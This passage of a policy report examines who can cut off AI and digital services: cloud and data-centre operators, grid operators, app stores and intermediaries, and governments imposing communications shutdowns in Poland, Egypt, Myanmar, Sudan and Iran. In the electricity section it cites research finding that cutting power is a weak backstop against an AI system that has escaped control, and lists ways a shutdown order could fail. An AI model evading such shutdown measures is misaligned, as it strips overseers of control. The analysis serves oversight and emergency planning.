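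Microsoft had a longer outage in November 2026, which lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes according to the company's preliminary review, as summarised in EconoTimes' *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (2026). Microsoft's gateway software had contained a defect since July. It became serious when the company shifted traffic from Teams, its chat and meeting service, to a gateway that also handled email and had lost nearly 14% of its capacity. At the worst point, more than 80% of that gateway's servers were not responding. Most affected users lost access to email, but UA.News' *Widespread Disruptions in the U.S. and the “Cyberapocalypse” on November 17* (2026) also lists Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, among the affected services. The outage reached 74 countries and territories, according to figures from the monitoring site Downdetector in CityNews' *The Outage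 Flu of 2026* (2026).

The three outages had different causes, but in each, a fault in shared software spread much further than the loss of one building normally would. A deliberate attempt to shut services down could spread as far, but it might not last as long, because the engineers who ended these outages would try to end it too, unless the person responsible had authority over them.

One person with the right access can quickly take many servers offline. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017) describes how, in February 2017, an employee following an established procedure tried to remove a few servers from the billing system of Amazon's storage service, but entered part of the command incorrectly and removed many more. Credentials can also fail suddenly. The Stack describes an incident in which an automatic system at Microsoft replaced a security key by mistake, so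 the management software for its Azure cloud could no longer fetch the rules that determine who has access. The incident affected users of Azure Government, the version of the cloud for American public bodies. Agencies that might need to respond to an emergency can therefore lose the ability to manage their own systems.

### When a provider decides for itself

Companies have also used these powers deliberately, without a government order. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September the company announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

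Microsoft could be selective because it knew which subscriptions belonged to the unit. Other Israeli customers kept their services, and the company said its cybersecurity work in the country would continue. It also said its review had relied on its own business records, not the customer's data. This reassures customers who worry about their privacy, but a provider may have to rely on bills, contracts and emails to judge how someone is using a service.

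The decision came seven weeks after the Guardian's report. By then, according to the newspaper's sources, the unit had moved its data off Microsoft's servers and planned to use Amazon's. If so, the suspension mainly ended Microsoft's involvement in the surveillance and did little to stop the surveillance itself. A model offered by only one company would be harder to replace than storage space.

In September 2022, Ukraine wanted to use SpaceX's Starlink satellite service for an attack on the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, later wrote that he had refused an emergency request to turn on coverage there because it would have made the company complicit in a major act of war. His biographer, Walter Isaacson, had written that Musk ordered engineers to switch off existing coverage, but corrected this after Musk disputed it. The difference matters because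 a customer is more likely to have a contractual claim when a company cuts off existing coverage than when it declines to extend it.

Reuters reported in July 2025 that Elon Musk had ordered Starlink coverage cut during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in autumn 2022, and that at least a hundred terminals lost their connection in areas including Kherson. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. In February 2023 the company's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said it had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using Starlink to control drones. SpaceX was therefore limiting a particular use as well as coverage of particular places. A geographic block can have precise boundaries, but it affects everyone inside them, including medics and civilians.

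A good argument for leaving companies this freedom is that a provider allowed to refuse a customer can stop an abuse within days, even where no statute applies or the government is the abuser. A rule that forced companies to serve every public body would make compelled use much easier. But Musk's decisions affected a war, and Ukraine had no independent body it could quickly appeal to. Microsoft's process was slower and involved an outside law firm, though the company still made the final decision. Companies could keep the freedom to refuse but be required to have more than one person approve a cut-off and to record the reasons. One executive would then find it harder to use that freedom on behalf of a faction.

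### Data-centre operators

A data-centre operator can cut power to a row of equipment or the whole site almost instantly, but restarting the equipment safely takes longer. The Stack reports that an emergency power-off system at a Microsoft data centre in the western United States activated unexpectedly and cut power to some computing and storage racks. CRN's *Microsoft 365 Nine-Hour-Plus Outage* describes a power interruption in the same cloud region in January 2026, which was probably the same incident. Microsoft recovered the hardware in about two hours, but problems with new and recently changed machines continued for another five and a half hours.

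The operator can close an AI company's hall alone if the company rents a separate one, but if customers share servers, a power cut affects all of them. Colgan and colleagues expect some operators to be unwilling or impossible to reach in an emergency, and note that getting a court order against them would take time. An operator that cooperates with a faction can stop the machines in its building, but it can't direct the model running on them without the tenant's credentials.

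Cloud companies guard against losing a building by dividing each region into at least three availability zones, which are groups of data centres with separate power and network connections. In AWS regions, the zones are within 100 kilometres of one another. If one data centre fails, the others are supposed to take over its work, and usually do. But Mike Chapple of the University of Notre Dame warned in AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) that losing several data centres could leave too little capacity.

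The war with Iran tested that arrangement in early March 2026, when Iranian drones hit two AWS facilities in the United Arab Emirates and another drone damaged a third in Bahrain when it landed nearby. The strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and water from firefighting caused further harm. AWS at first estimated that restoring power and connectivity would take at least a day, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026). Several Emirati banks had trouble with their apps and phone services at about the same time, but The National could not establish whether the damage to AWS was the cause. Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026) reported that power had been cut because of the fire risk and that AWS was still waiting for permission to restore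 it. Whoever could grant that permission was therefore also an intervention owner, at least for a few days.

The first estimate was far too optimistic. A second zone in Bahrain failed in April, which took the whole region offline. In September, Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported that Amazon's sites in the two countries were still offline and that the damage was testing the Gulf states' multibillion-dollar plans for AI. On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not recover data that customers had stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of the three Emirati zones. Markovic (2026) explains in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that the damage in Bahrain had spread across more zones than the company's design could withstand. Most customers had already moved elsewhere, using backups where they had them.

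Physical damage in the Gulf lasted much longer than any of the software outages, but its effects stayed local. In March, AP contrasted the limited disruption from the strikes with the worldwide effects of earlier AWS software faults. But a physical fault at one site can also have wide effects. On 20 October 2026, a power fault at a single Google data centre in London affected 38 cloud services, and customers of the banking app Revolut lost card payments and transfers across Europe, according to CityNews. How far the disruption spreads depends on whether customers have arranged to run their services elsewhere.

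A large AI service's weights are easy to copy, so a developer that stores them in several countries will still have its model if it loses a building. It is harder to find spare chips, or to replace records or specially trained versions that a customer kept in only one place.

### Electricity suppliers

A utility or grid operator can disconnect a site, but it cannot choose which computers inside lose power. Colgan and colleagues conclude that cutting power is at best a weak backstop against an AI system that has escaped control. They identify five ways an order to cut power could fail, including difficulty finding the machines, backup power on site, and uncertainty about which laws and institutions apply. They find that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the power quickly enough. If private companies refused to act voluntarily, the realistic way to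 shut down a system would be through the courts.

The finding applies to a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware. In a catastrophic emergency, officials might quickly set the legal obstacles aside, and a faction attempting a coup might do so much sooner. The law would then delay a careful government more than it would delay the faction, but the generators would hinder both.

Backup power is a practical obstacle to shutting down a data centre by cutting its grid supply. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which it kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. In Virginia, the leading American region for data centres, about 70 sites dropped off the grid in July 2024 after a transmission failure, and about 40 switched abruptly to their own generators in February 2025 when a high-voltage line developed a fault. A fire at a substation in Loudoun County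 that summer left data centres on backup power for several days, according to Virginia's environmental regulator, cited in Gottlieb's *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*. If a service can run for days without the grid, its operator has time to move the work elsewhere, and officials could back down or lose in court before it stops.

Disconnecting a very large site can also harm people who have nothing to do with it. A grid must balance supply and demand from moment to moment, so suddenly losing a big customer leaves it with too much power. In July 2026 one data centre disconnected from PJM, the grid that serves 67 million customers in 13 states, and lights flickered in homes from Washington to Chicago, 404 Media reported. John Moura of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees the reliability of the continent's grids, has warned that they are not designed to cope with losing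 data centres of 1,500 megawatts, according to Quartz (2026). An official who ordered a utility to cut off several such sites at once could therefore cause blackouts elsewhere. A controlled, gradual reduction would be safer for the grid but would warn the data centre's operator.

Grid operators have plans to cut off data centres to save electricity for other customers. According to a newsletter from the design company ZURB, the grid operator PJM intends to disconnect data centres of 50 megawatts or more during power shortages, starting in June 2027. It would usually give between 30 minutes and a few days of warning, and would pay the data centres' operators. Because the data centres can keep computing on diesel generators, officials could not rely on such a plan to shut down AI services in an emergency unless someone also had the authority to stop the generators.

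Some new sites will depend on utilities even less. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that the risk analysts Occam Edge counted 12 projects that use on-site power as their main supply, with an announced capacity of about 10.6 gigawatts. A grid operator would have little or nothing to disconnect at these sites, so the power plant's operator and fuel supplier would control their electricity instead. On-site power can also fail, as it did in July 2026, when a small off-grid data centre in Virginia lost its gas turbines for 24 hours and had to run on backup diesel generators.

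Officials have more influence over such a site before it opens. That same month, New Mexico's top land official rejected a gas pipeline for Project Jupiter, a 2.5-gigawatt campus that Oracle is developing as part of its Stargate venture with OpenAI. Axios reports that the decision could contribute to a years-long delay.

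## App stores, cloud marketplaces and internet intermediaries

Apple or Google can remove an AI app from a country's app store within a day, without needing access to the model or the machines that run it. Other intermediaries between a running AI service and its users include cloud marketplaces, the login systems employers use, the companies that direct and carry web traffic, and the sites that offer model files for download. Some intermediaries can cut off existing users, while others can only keep new users out.

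| Intermediary | Can it block new users? | Can it block existing users? | What can they use instead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| App store | Yes | Not directly, but it can withhold updates | The service's website or, on most Android phones, a copy of the app from elsewhere |
| Maker of an operating system with a built-in assistant | Yes | Yes, but only from the assistant | A separate app or the website |
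| Cloud marketplace | Yes | Yes | The developer's own service or another cloud |
| Workplace login system | Yes, at that workplace | Yes, often only after their current session ends | A personal account, if the employer allows it |
| Domain-name company | Yes | Yes, though some devices remember the address for a while | A new domain name |
| Content-delivery company | Yes | Yes | A rival company or the service's own network |
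| Model-hosting site | Yes | No | Another site, or a copy from someone who has one |

The maker of an operating system can redirect users as well as block them. In December 2024 Apple began letting Siri, the iPhone's assistant, pass questions to ChatGPT. A company in that position could send those questions to a different model, and users would not know unless the device showed which model answered.

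Cloud marketplaces such as Amazon Bedrock sell many developers' models through one account. A marketplace can remove a model from sale, which keeps new customers out, or refuse all requests for it, which also breaks the products that existing customers have built on it. Those customers can usually buy the same model elsewhere, but they need a new contract and some new code, and a government agency may need a new security approval.

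Many employers let staff sign in to all their software with one account, using a system from a company such as Microsoft or Okta. An administrator can remove an AI service for everyone or block it for named people. Login systems are therefore well suited to selective denial, such as cutting off one minister's office without affecting other offices.

A domain-name company or a content-delivery company, which carries websites' traffic and filters out attacks, can make an AI service unreachable without any access to the model, as Cloudflare's accidental outage in November 2025 showed. A site that hosts model files, such as Hugging Face, has less power over existing users, because it cannot recall the copies they have downloaded.

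### DeepSeek in Italy and Germany

On 28 January 2025, Italy's privacy regulator asked DeepSeek how it handled personal data and gave it 20 days to reply. DeepSeek's chatbot app, then at the top of the download charts, disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores in less than 24 hours. The Star's *Italy removes DeepSeek from Google, Apple app stores* (2025) credited the removal to Italy, but the regulator's head, Pasquale Stanzione, told the Italian news agency ANSA (2025) that he did not know whether his office had caused it. DeepSeek later told the regulator that it had withdrawn the app itself, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing*. If that is true, a request for information was enough to make DeepSeek withdraw the app.

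The removal had little effect on existing users, whose installed copies kept working, and other European stores reportedly still offered the app. DeepSeek's website was also open to Italians on 30 January, although the company was restricting new sign-ups because of attacks on its systems. By the next day the regulator had ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, as ANSA reported in *Privacy authority opens probe into DeepSeek* (2025). That order covered uses the stores could not block, since nobody can use the chatbot without sending it data. But it would work only if DeepSeek complied, and the company argued that it did not operate in Italy and that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) did not apply to it.

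Apple and Google are easier for a European regulator to reach than a foreign developer such as DeepSeek. On 6 May 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to withdraw its apps from the German stores or make its transfers of personal data to China lawful (Berlin Data Protection Commissioner, 2025). DeepSeek did neither, so on 27 June Kamp reported the app to the European subsidiaries that run Apple's and Google's stores as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. The two companies had to review the complaint but could decide for themselves whether to remove the app.

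The Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* objects that this procedure makes app stores judge difficult legal disputes, and that an app could become "illegal" in one country and remain acceptable in another without any binding ruling. The objection is serious in a political crisis, because a store that receives a notice on official letterhead has little to gain by keeping someone else's app on sale. A faction that controlled a regulator might therefore get an app removed without having to prove its case.

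### The TikTok interruption

The interruption of TikTok in January 2025 is unusually well measured, although TikTok is a video app, not an AI service. It had 170 million American users. In April 2024 Congress had passed a law against apps controlled by foreign adversaries, which named TikTok and its Chinese parent company, ByteDance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of TikTok Under the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications* (2024), the law prohibits third parties from providing certain services that distribute, maintain or update such an app in the United States. App stores and hosting companies that continued to serve TikTok therefore faced penalties even if ByteDance ignored the law. The president may also designate other apps and websites that meet the law's criteria, according to the US Department of Justice's *Foreign Adversary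 Apps*. These could include a foreign company's chatbot.

The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January, two days before it took effect. The Biden administration had said it would leave enforcement to Donald Trump, who would take office on 20 January. TikTok nevertheless shut itself down in the United States at about 10:30 p.m. Eastern time on 18 January. It began to return 14 hours later, after Trump assured its service providers that they would face no penalties. The law had not changed, but the providers' legal risk depended mostly on whether his administration would enforce it.

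They judged that risk differently. Search Engine Land's *TikTok restores service in the U.S., credits Trump for reprieve* reports that Oracle and Akamai, which hosted and delivered TikTok, helped to restore it while Apple and Google kept it out of their stores. *TikTok Emerges from Shutdown Without Bytedance's US CDN*, by Doug Madory of the network analysis company Kentik, reports that ByteDance's own delivery network carried more of TikTok's American traffic than any other before the shutdown and none afterwards, with Akamai, Fastly and CDN77 taking over its share. A service that already uses several delivery networks can apparently replace the largest of them overnight.

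The different responses allow a comparison between a full shutdown and removal from the stores. *The fall and rise of TikTok (traffic)* (Tomé, 2025) tracked how often devices looked up site addresses through Cloudflare's directory service. Look-ups for TikTok and related sites fell by as much as 85% during the shutdown. By midnight on 20 January they were 7% below their earlier level, and on 31 January they were about 10% below, according to a Cloudflare figure in PYMNTS's *TikTok Traffic Ramps Back Up as Creators Look Elsewhere*. TikTok had therefore kept roughly nine-tenths of its traffic with the service running but the app missing from the stores.

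Over a couple of weeks, removing TikTok from the stores had far less effect than switching off the service. A longer removal would do more damage, as people replaced their phones and old versions of the app stopped working properly. Look-ups are also not a count of users, and some people may have left TikTok for reasons unrelated to the stores.

When TikTok shut down in the United States, some users moved to a rival. Look-ups for alternatives to TikTok, mainly RedNote, were 291% higher that day than a week earlier. RedNote is also Chinese, so a law meant to reduce Chinese influence over what Americans watch briefly led some of them to another Chinese app. People who lose an AI service may likewise switch to one that worries the authorities at least as much.

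### Apple's location block in 2026

Apple responded to the law in January 2025 by blocking downloads of 11 ByteDance apps. People who had already installed the apps could keep using them but could not reinstall them after deleting them, according to an Apple support page described in 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly geoblocking downloads and updates of ByteDance-owned apps in the US* (2026).

Apple later let the apps back into its American store. In late January 2026, around the time a joint venture took over TikTok's American business, iPhone users in the United States began to report a stricter block that stopped them from downloading or updating ByteDance's Chinese apps, even with a valid Chinese App Store account. Slashdot's *Apple Blocks US Users From Downloading ByteDance's Chinese Apps*, which quotes WIRED's investigation, lists the AI chatbot Doubao among them. Apple did not comment, but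 heise's *ByteDance apps from China blocked in US Apple Store* suggests Apple was trying to comply with the 2024 law.

The new block depended on where the phone was, so a visitor from Shanghai could not update Doubao while in Chicago. WIRED found that Android users had less trouble because their phones place fewer restrictions on downloads. Apple's store is therefore closer to a chokepoint than Google's.

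### China's examination restrictions

Chinese AI companies went further in June 2025 by restricting their own services, which affected existing users immediately. They did this during the gaokao, the national university entrance exam, which about 13.4 million students sat between 7 and 10 June. Ding (2025) reported in *Alibaba, Tencent freeze AI tools during high-stakes China exam* that Tencent's Yuanbao and Moonshot's Kimi suspended photo recognition during exam hours. Both told users this was to keep the exam fair.

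The restrictions varied by company. City News Service's *AI Platforms to Restrict Exam Assistance Features During Gaokao* (2026) reports that Kimi refused every image, while Doubao accepted a landscape photograph but rejected an exam question. Alibaba's Tongyi app disabled photo-based problem solving but still recognised other pictures. Zhang (2025), in *China's Gaokao Puts Domestic AI Models to the Test*, found that platforms also restricted text, blocking keywords such as "Gaokao" and the names of exam subjects. DeepSeek was the strictest, but it gave fairly good answers to more general prompts. A commentary from Nanyang Technological University, *It's time our exams caught up with the future* (2025), claims that some entire services went offline, but the app-by-app accounts describe a partial restriction.

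It is less clear who asked the companies to act. On 30 May 2025 the education ministry, the internet regulator and the police ministry announced a crackdown on exam-related offences. According to Zhang, it targeted fraudulent study materials and products advertised as predicting the questions, not chatbots that read photographs. The Nanyang commentary calls the companies' action voluntary but notes that many people saw it as coordinated.

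Events before the 2026 exam suggest how both could be true. On 26 May a Doubao representative said that the app would suspend photo-based problem solving, although official notices had not arrived. Baidu had also received no instructions. iFlytek, another AI company, still expected all the major models to impose some limits. Three days later the state broadcaster reported that every major platform it had contacted planned special controls, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Also Pauses* (2026). Ministries had already held a meeting on exam security. The companies may have known what officials wanted without being told, or they may have received private instructions that customer-service staff did not know about.

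The 2026 plan again limited the photo restrictions to exam hours and did not affect everyday questions, but it also covered online homework tools. Each company's restriction would have had little effect unless its rivals joined in, because a student could switch apps in seconds. Coordination was feasible because there were only a few companies and they all answered to the same government.

Nobody has shown that the restrictions prevented cheating. Zhang knew of no publicly reported case of AI-enabled cheating in the gaokao, and exam halls already banned phones and used signal jammers. University students, who were not taking the gaokao, complained that they had lost their study aids during their own finals.

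A government could use the same arrangement for a few days to stop chatbots from discussing a disputed election. Most people would find their apps working normally. The exam restrictions came with an on-screen explanation, but a faction could leave it out or have the chatbot give a bland answer instead.

### How much control of distribution is worth

The case for controlling distribution rests on the small number of companies involved. Apple and Google run the main app stores in most countries outside China, and both have staff and assets that governments can reach. China shows how much a government can restrict an app store. In March 2023, 11,026 of the 40,049 apps researchers checked were missing from Apple's Chinese store, the highest share of any of its 175 stores, according to Global Voices' *Censorship and isolation as China bans thousands of mobile apps* (2024).

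Users still find ways around such controls. They can reach a website without an app store, and a virtual private network (VPN) can make them appear to be in another country. Hong Kong Free Press' *China's students leap Great Firewall to get homework help from ChatGPT* (2023) quotes an admissions counsellor in Suzhou saying that more than two dozen of his students were using ChatGPT to prepare applications, despite the national firewall. Open-weight models are even harder to control, because a downloaded copy works without an internet connection. A student with a suitable computer could have put exam questions to a downloaded DeepSeek model while the company's own app blocked them.

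Each of these workarounds takes some effort or skill, and many people will not bother. People also usually get VPN apps from app stores, so a government that controls the stores can make VPNs harder to get. Control of distribution therefore works better against casual users than determined ones.

The value of removing an AI app from app stores depends on whom it is meant to stop. Authorities trying to keep a dangerous capability from a few skilled people will probably fail, because those people are the most likely to have a VPN or a downloaded model. A faction that wants to influence what most of the public hears can tolerate some people getting around the removal. Even then, removal would be too slow for a crisis lasting days, since people who have already installed the app keep it. Login systems, content-delivery companies and the developers themselves can cut off existing users much sooner.

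## What happened when governments and armed groups cut communications networks

Cutting a country off from the internet stops every AI service hosted abroad, along with bank transfers, maps and calls to relatives overseas. Governments do it often. *Strategic disruptions* (Miner, 2025) counts 1,118 shutdowns in 77 countries since 2016, and *KeepItOn Internet Shutdowns 2025 Annual Report* (Access Now, 2026) lists 95 in Myanmar, 65 in India and 11 in Iran in a single year. In the five countries below, governments or armed groups cut communications while fighting to take or keep power.

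| Case | Who ordered the cut | Control point | How complete it was | Ways around it | Effect on the side that imposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, December 1981 | General Jaruzelski's government | The state telephone network | Almost total for the public | Travellers and, for a few days, news agencies' cables | It caught its opponents by surprise, but some strikes continued |
| Egypt, January 2011 | President Mubarak's government | Internet and mobile operators | Nationwide, for about six days online | Meeting in person | Protests spread, and Mubarak fell two weeks later |
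| Myanmar, from February 2021 | The generals who had seized power | Internet and mobile operators | Repeated cuts, many of them at night | VPNs, when the network was up | Protests continued, and so did the cuts |
| Sudan, February 2024 | Probably the Rapid Support Forces | Operators' data centres in Khartoum | All three main networks at the worst point | Starlink, then a new data centre | It lost its hold over the largest network |
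| Iran, 2025 and 2026 | The national authorities | The state's international gateway | About 1% of normal at the lowest point | Starlink and Bluetooth messaging | They stayed in power at a high economic cost |

### Poland

On the night of 12 December 1981, General Wojciech Jaruzelski imposed martial law in Poland to break Solidarity, an independent trade union with ten million members. He headed the Communist party, the government and the defence ministry. According to Kozłowski on the website Polish History, Jaruzelski and his aides prepared in secret and hoped that a fast operation would paralyse the union. They sent out 80,000 soldiers and more than 60,000 militiamen and secret policemen.

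That evening, Solidarity's branches used telex, a network for sending typed messages, to warn headquarters about troops and columns of tanks, according to Past Daily's *Poland Declares State of War*. Time's *The government uses force after new defiance by the union* reports that the lines abroad went dead late in the evening and that police vans reached the union's Warsaw offices at midnight. The cutoff at that hour kept the branches from comparing reports or agreeing on a response.

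According to Kuryer Polski's *Martial Law 1981*, the public's telephones were dead by morning, and people could not even call an ambulance or the fire brigade. Journalists at the big foreign news agencies could still send reports by cable, but those lines were also dead by the middle of the week. OSA Archivum's *All the Telephone and Telex Lines are Disconnected* describes how Radio Free Europe, an American-funded station that broadcast to the Soviet bloc, then had to rely on travellers and Polish state media for news.

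Resistance continued without telephones. On 22 December the state-run Radio Warsaw said that nearly 3,000 miners were holding two coal mines in Silesia, according to Past Daily's *December 22, 1981*. Nobody can separate the effect of the cut from that of the troops and mass arrests that came with it, but the cut probably contributed most in the first few hours. Smithsonian Magazine's *Poland's War* reports that when the telephones came back, callers heard a recording saying that their conversation was being monitored. After the initial shock, the government could learn more by listening to calls than by blocking them.

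### Egypt

The internet consists of many separately run networks. Each network uses the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can deliver traffic to, and the neighbours pass the announcement on. A router in Tokyo can send a message to Cairo because it has received an announcement that began with an Egyptian operator.

In January 2011, after days of protest against President Hosni Mubarak, Egypt's government ordered network operators to disconnect. It needed to send only a few orders because a few large providers carried most of the traffic. An operator's engineers can carry out such an order by configuring the routers at the edge of its network to withdraw the announced routes to its addresses. Neighbouring networks delete those routes and pass the withdrawal on. Routers abroad soon have no path to those addresses and discard anything sent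 to them. Users in Cairo may still be able to send a request out, but the reply cannot reach them.

*Chocolatine* (2019), a paper on detecting outages, shows Egypt's 2011 shutdown in data from a "network telescope", a large block of unused internet addresses in California. Infected and misconfigured machines worldwide constantly send stray traffic to such addresses, so a country that suddenly stops sending any has probably gone offline. The number of Egyptian addresses sending traffic to the telescope dropped sharply on 28 January and recovered by 3 February.

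Withdrawing routes can disconnect only part of a country. Iran used this method for part of its 2019 shutdown. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) found that networks elsewhere had routes to 85.1% of Iran's allocated address blocks before the shutdown and 54.7% at the lowest point. The authorities used other means to block traffic to many of the blocks that still had routes.

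Cutting the networks seems to have hurt Mubarak. In *Decentralization of Revolutionary Unrest*, Hassanpour (2017) compares 25 January, when the networks were working, with 28 January, when they were not. Protests in Cairo had centred on Tahrir Square, but on the 28th they broke out all over the city. By 6 p.m. the police could not cope and the government called in the army, which stayed practically neutral. Mubarak left office on 11 February.

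Hassanpour gives several reasons. In comments quoted in Gizmodo's *Shutting Down the Internet Only Accelerates Revolutions*, he says the cut drew in people who had taken no interest in politics and made others go out to talk in person. He adds in his book that without long-distance communication, local groups took the lead and protest became more decentralised.

His argument uses a threshold model. As Slee (2011) describes it in notes on an early draft, each person decides whether to protest based on how many of their neighbours are protesting, and a few people will protest whatever anyone else does. In an invented example, a town has 1,000 residents, of whom 10 will protest regardless, and everyone else joins once 10% of the people they can observe are protesting. If everyone follows the news online, they see that 1% of the town is protesting and stay at home. If the network goes down and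 each resident can see only ten neighbours, anyone living beside a protester sees that 10% are protesting and joins, and the protest then spreads from street to street.

In the same model, a blackout can also slow protests. If 150 of the residents were already protesting, news of the protest would bring out the whole town, and cutting the network would at least delay that. The model therefore does not show that shutdowns generally backfire. Egypt is also a single case, and 28 January was a Friday, when midday prayers bring crowds together anyway. Hassanpour's explanation fits the events, but he cannot rule out that protests would have spread that day even with the network on.

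### Myanmar

The generals who seized power in Myanmar on 1 February 2021 had operators cut the internet that day and then night after night. People used VPNs to get around blocks on particular sites, but VPNs don't work without an internet connection.

Research on Myanmar suggests why the generals wanted to cut the network and why they might later want to restore it. A World Bank blog post on the research reports that internet access initially increased protests by 8–9% but had no similar effect on armed clashes or attacks on civilians. In the longer run, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Technology of Liberation or Control?*, places with internet access had more political violence and more military control. The researchers conclude that the effect depends on how well a government can monitor and influence the network. Poland's government similarly reopened the telephones and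 listened in.

### Sudan

Sudan's army cut the internet when it seized power in October 2021. In April 2023 the army went to war with the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, which took most of the capital, Khartoum. The country's three main telecom operators had built their networks around data centres there. Dabanga's *Communications blackout continues in large parts of Sudan* reports that the RSF gained control of the main data centres of all three.

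Internet traffic in Sudan collapsed on 2 February 2024. Cloudflare's data show the disruption starting at 4:15 p.m. local time, and IODA, a separate outage monitor, recorded the drop at about 4:30, according to Global Voices. Sudatel, the state-owned company behind the Sudani brand, and MTN went completely offline that afternoon. They had 53% and 21% of the internet market, by the Internet Society's figures, or about three-quarters together. The third operator, Zain, kept working in some areas until 7 February.

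Global Voices reports that the RSF shut down MTN's and Sudani's switchboards, sabotaged Zain's equipment and threatened to destroy more. The RSF did not admit this, and in The EastAfrican's *RSF brings down telecoms networks across Sudan, sources say*, an RSF source denied any involvement. In Sudan Tribune's *Sudan experiences widespread internet outage amidst war and accusation*, an official accused the army of cutting off parts of Darfur, Khartoum and other areas for months. That accusation may well be true, since Amnesty International's *Sudan* (2024) cites Access Now's finding that both sides had blocked communications in areas held by the other. But the RSF is more likely to have caused the February failure, because it held the buildings where the failure began.

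The RSF also had a motive for the blackout. Shepparton News' *Sudan left in the dark by RSF-imposed telecoms blackout* cites sources who said RSF soldiers had threatened a blackout unless engineers restored service in Darfur, which the RSF controlled and which had been offline for months. An industry official said the engineers lacked fuel and safe working conditions there. If so, the operators could not easily have met the demand.

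On 12 February, Sudani restored service to most cities without relying on Khartoum, according to Sudan Tribune's *Sudan's internet partially restored* (2024). It used a temporary data centre in Port Sudan, where the army's government had moved. MTN and Zain had not fully recovered, though Zain was reportedly trying to build its own centre in the same city. The Internet Society recorded the whole disruption as lasting more than 107 days.

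The blackout harmed civilians on both sides of the front. Millions needed online payments to buy food, and in parts of Khartoum state people charged a 30% commission to turn a bank transfer into cash. Some people used Starlink despite a government ban. The RSF had used up much of its leverage. Its soldiers could still wreck equipment in Khartoum, but the largest operator no longer depended on that equipment and now had a site in territory held by the RSF's enemy.

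### Iran

Nearly all traffic between Iran and other countries passes through one state company, the Telecommunication Infrastructure Company, so the authorities can cut it off without relying on each operator to carry out an order. During a shutdown, the company's routers now discard the traffic, and the authorities have largely stopped withdrawing routes. Most of the country's addresses therefore remain visible to the rest of the world, and anyone who monitors only the routes may think the network is working normally.

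Iran's government restricted internet access in June 2025, during a war with Israel, and said it was trying to prevent Israeli cyberattacks. International traffic fell by about 90%, but some domestic services stayed up (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026, *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown*).

The next cut came during mass protests. From 29 December 2025, users in some commercial and protest-prone districts reported outages and slow connections, which were too local to show up clearly in national figures. On 8 January 2026 the authorities cut off the whole country, and traffic fell to almost nothing in just over two hours. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that the number of reachable devices fell by 94–99% in state, commercial and mobile networks alike, which suggests one central authority had acted.

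At first the authorities also disabled Iran's domestic network, landlines and the special SIM cards that give privileged users wider access, which cut off some of their own people. In late January they moved to an allowlist, which blocks everything except approved services. Aceto and colleagues report that the list included ChatGPT, Google search, Gmail and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Instagram, Telegram, YouTube and X remained blocked. Overall traffic recovered to only a quarter of its former level.

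The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, and a much longer blackout began, lasting 2,093 hours, or about 87 days. The number of devices that outside scanners could see fell to between 10,000 and 11,000, about 1% of normal. Most of the machines that stayed reachable throughout belonged to infrastructure such as the mobile core, hosting companies and the state's backbone network.

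VPNs were useless because they need an ordinary connection to the outside. Activists had smuggled in about 50,000 Starlink terminals since 2022, but the dishes are illegal, expensive and easy to spot. In January, jamming destroyed up to 80% of the data sent over some Starlink connections, while there was little disruption in other areas. Some people tried Noghteha, an app that passes messages between nearby phones by Bluetooth and was downloaded more than 72,000 times in three days. Noghteha was based on an app with known security flaws, and nobody had independently checked it. Neither Starlink nor Noghteha could have given many people access to a large AI model running abroad.

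Dovhaniuk's *Internet restored in Iran, but with restrictions* reports that the shutdown caused losses of more than $6 million a day, and quotes the communications minister admitting serious damage to online businesses. Such figures are rough. *Free Discontinuity Regression* (2023), a statistics paper that tests its method on Indian shutdowns, notes that a commonly cited formula for these losses does not measure the effect on a local economy.

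Iran's officials disagreed about when to end the shutdown. A government committee approved the return of full access, but an administrative court suspended the decision, according to the Ukrainian news report *В Иране возобновилась работа интернета после трех месяцев блокировки* (Finance.ua). Service began to return on 26 May anyway, though use recovered more slowly than access. A day later, connectivity was at 86% of its earlier level but traffic was only at about 40%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iranians are back online after a months-long shutdown* (2026). A technology influencer in Isfahan told the newspaper that he had lost much of his audience. The newspaper also reports that officials had quietly kept full access for elites.

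Outside observers also had trouble telling how much had recovered. Scans after both of Iran's 2026 blackouts seemed to find 3.6 times as many devices as before. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that equipment at the country's gateway was answering for addresses with no device.

### Do shutdowns reduce unrest?

Simply comparing unrest with and without shutdowns is misleading, because governments order shutdowns where they expect the worst trouble. Riots will therefore often increase after a shutdown even if the shutdown has no effect. This problem affects much of the research on India, where state governments have carried out about half of the world's known shutdowns, as estimated in *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (Rydzak, 2019). The paper found that protests and riots tended to increase along with shutdowns, but this correlation doesn't establish that the shutdowns caused the increase.

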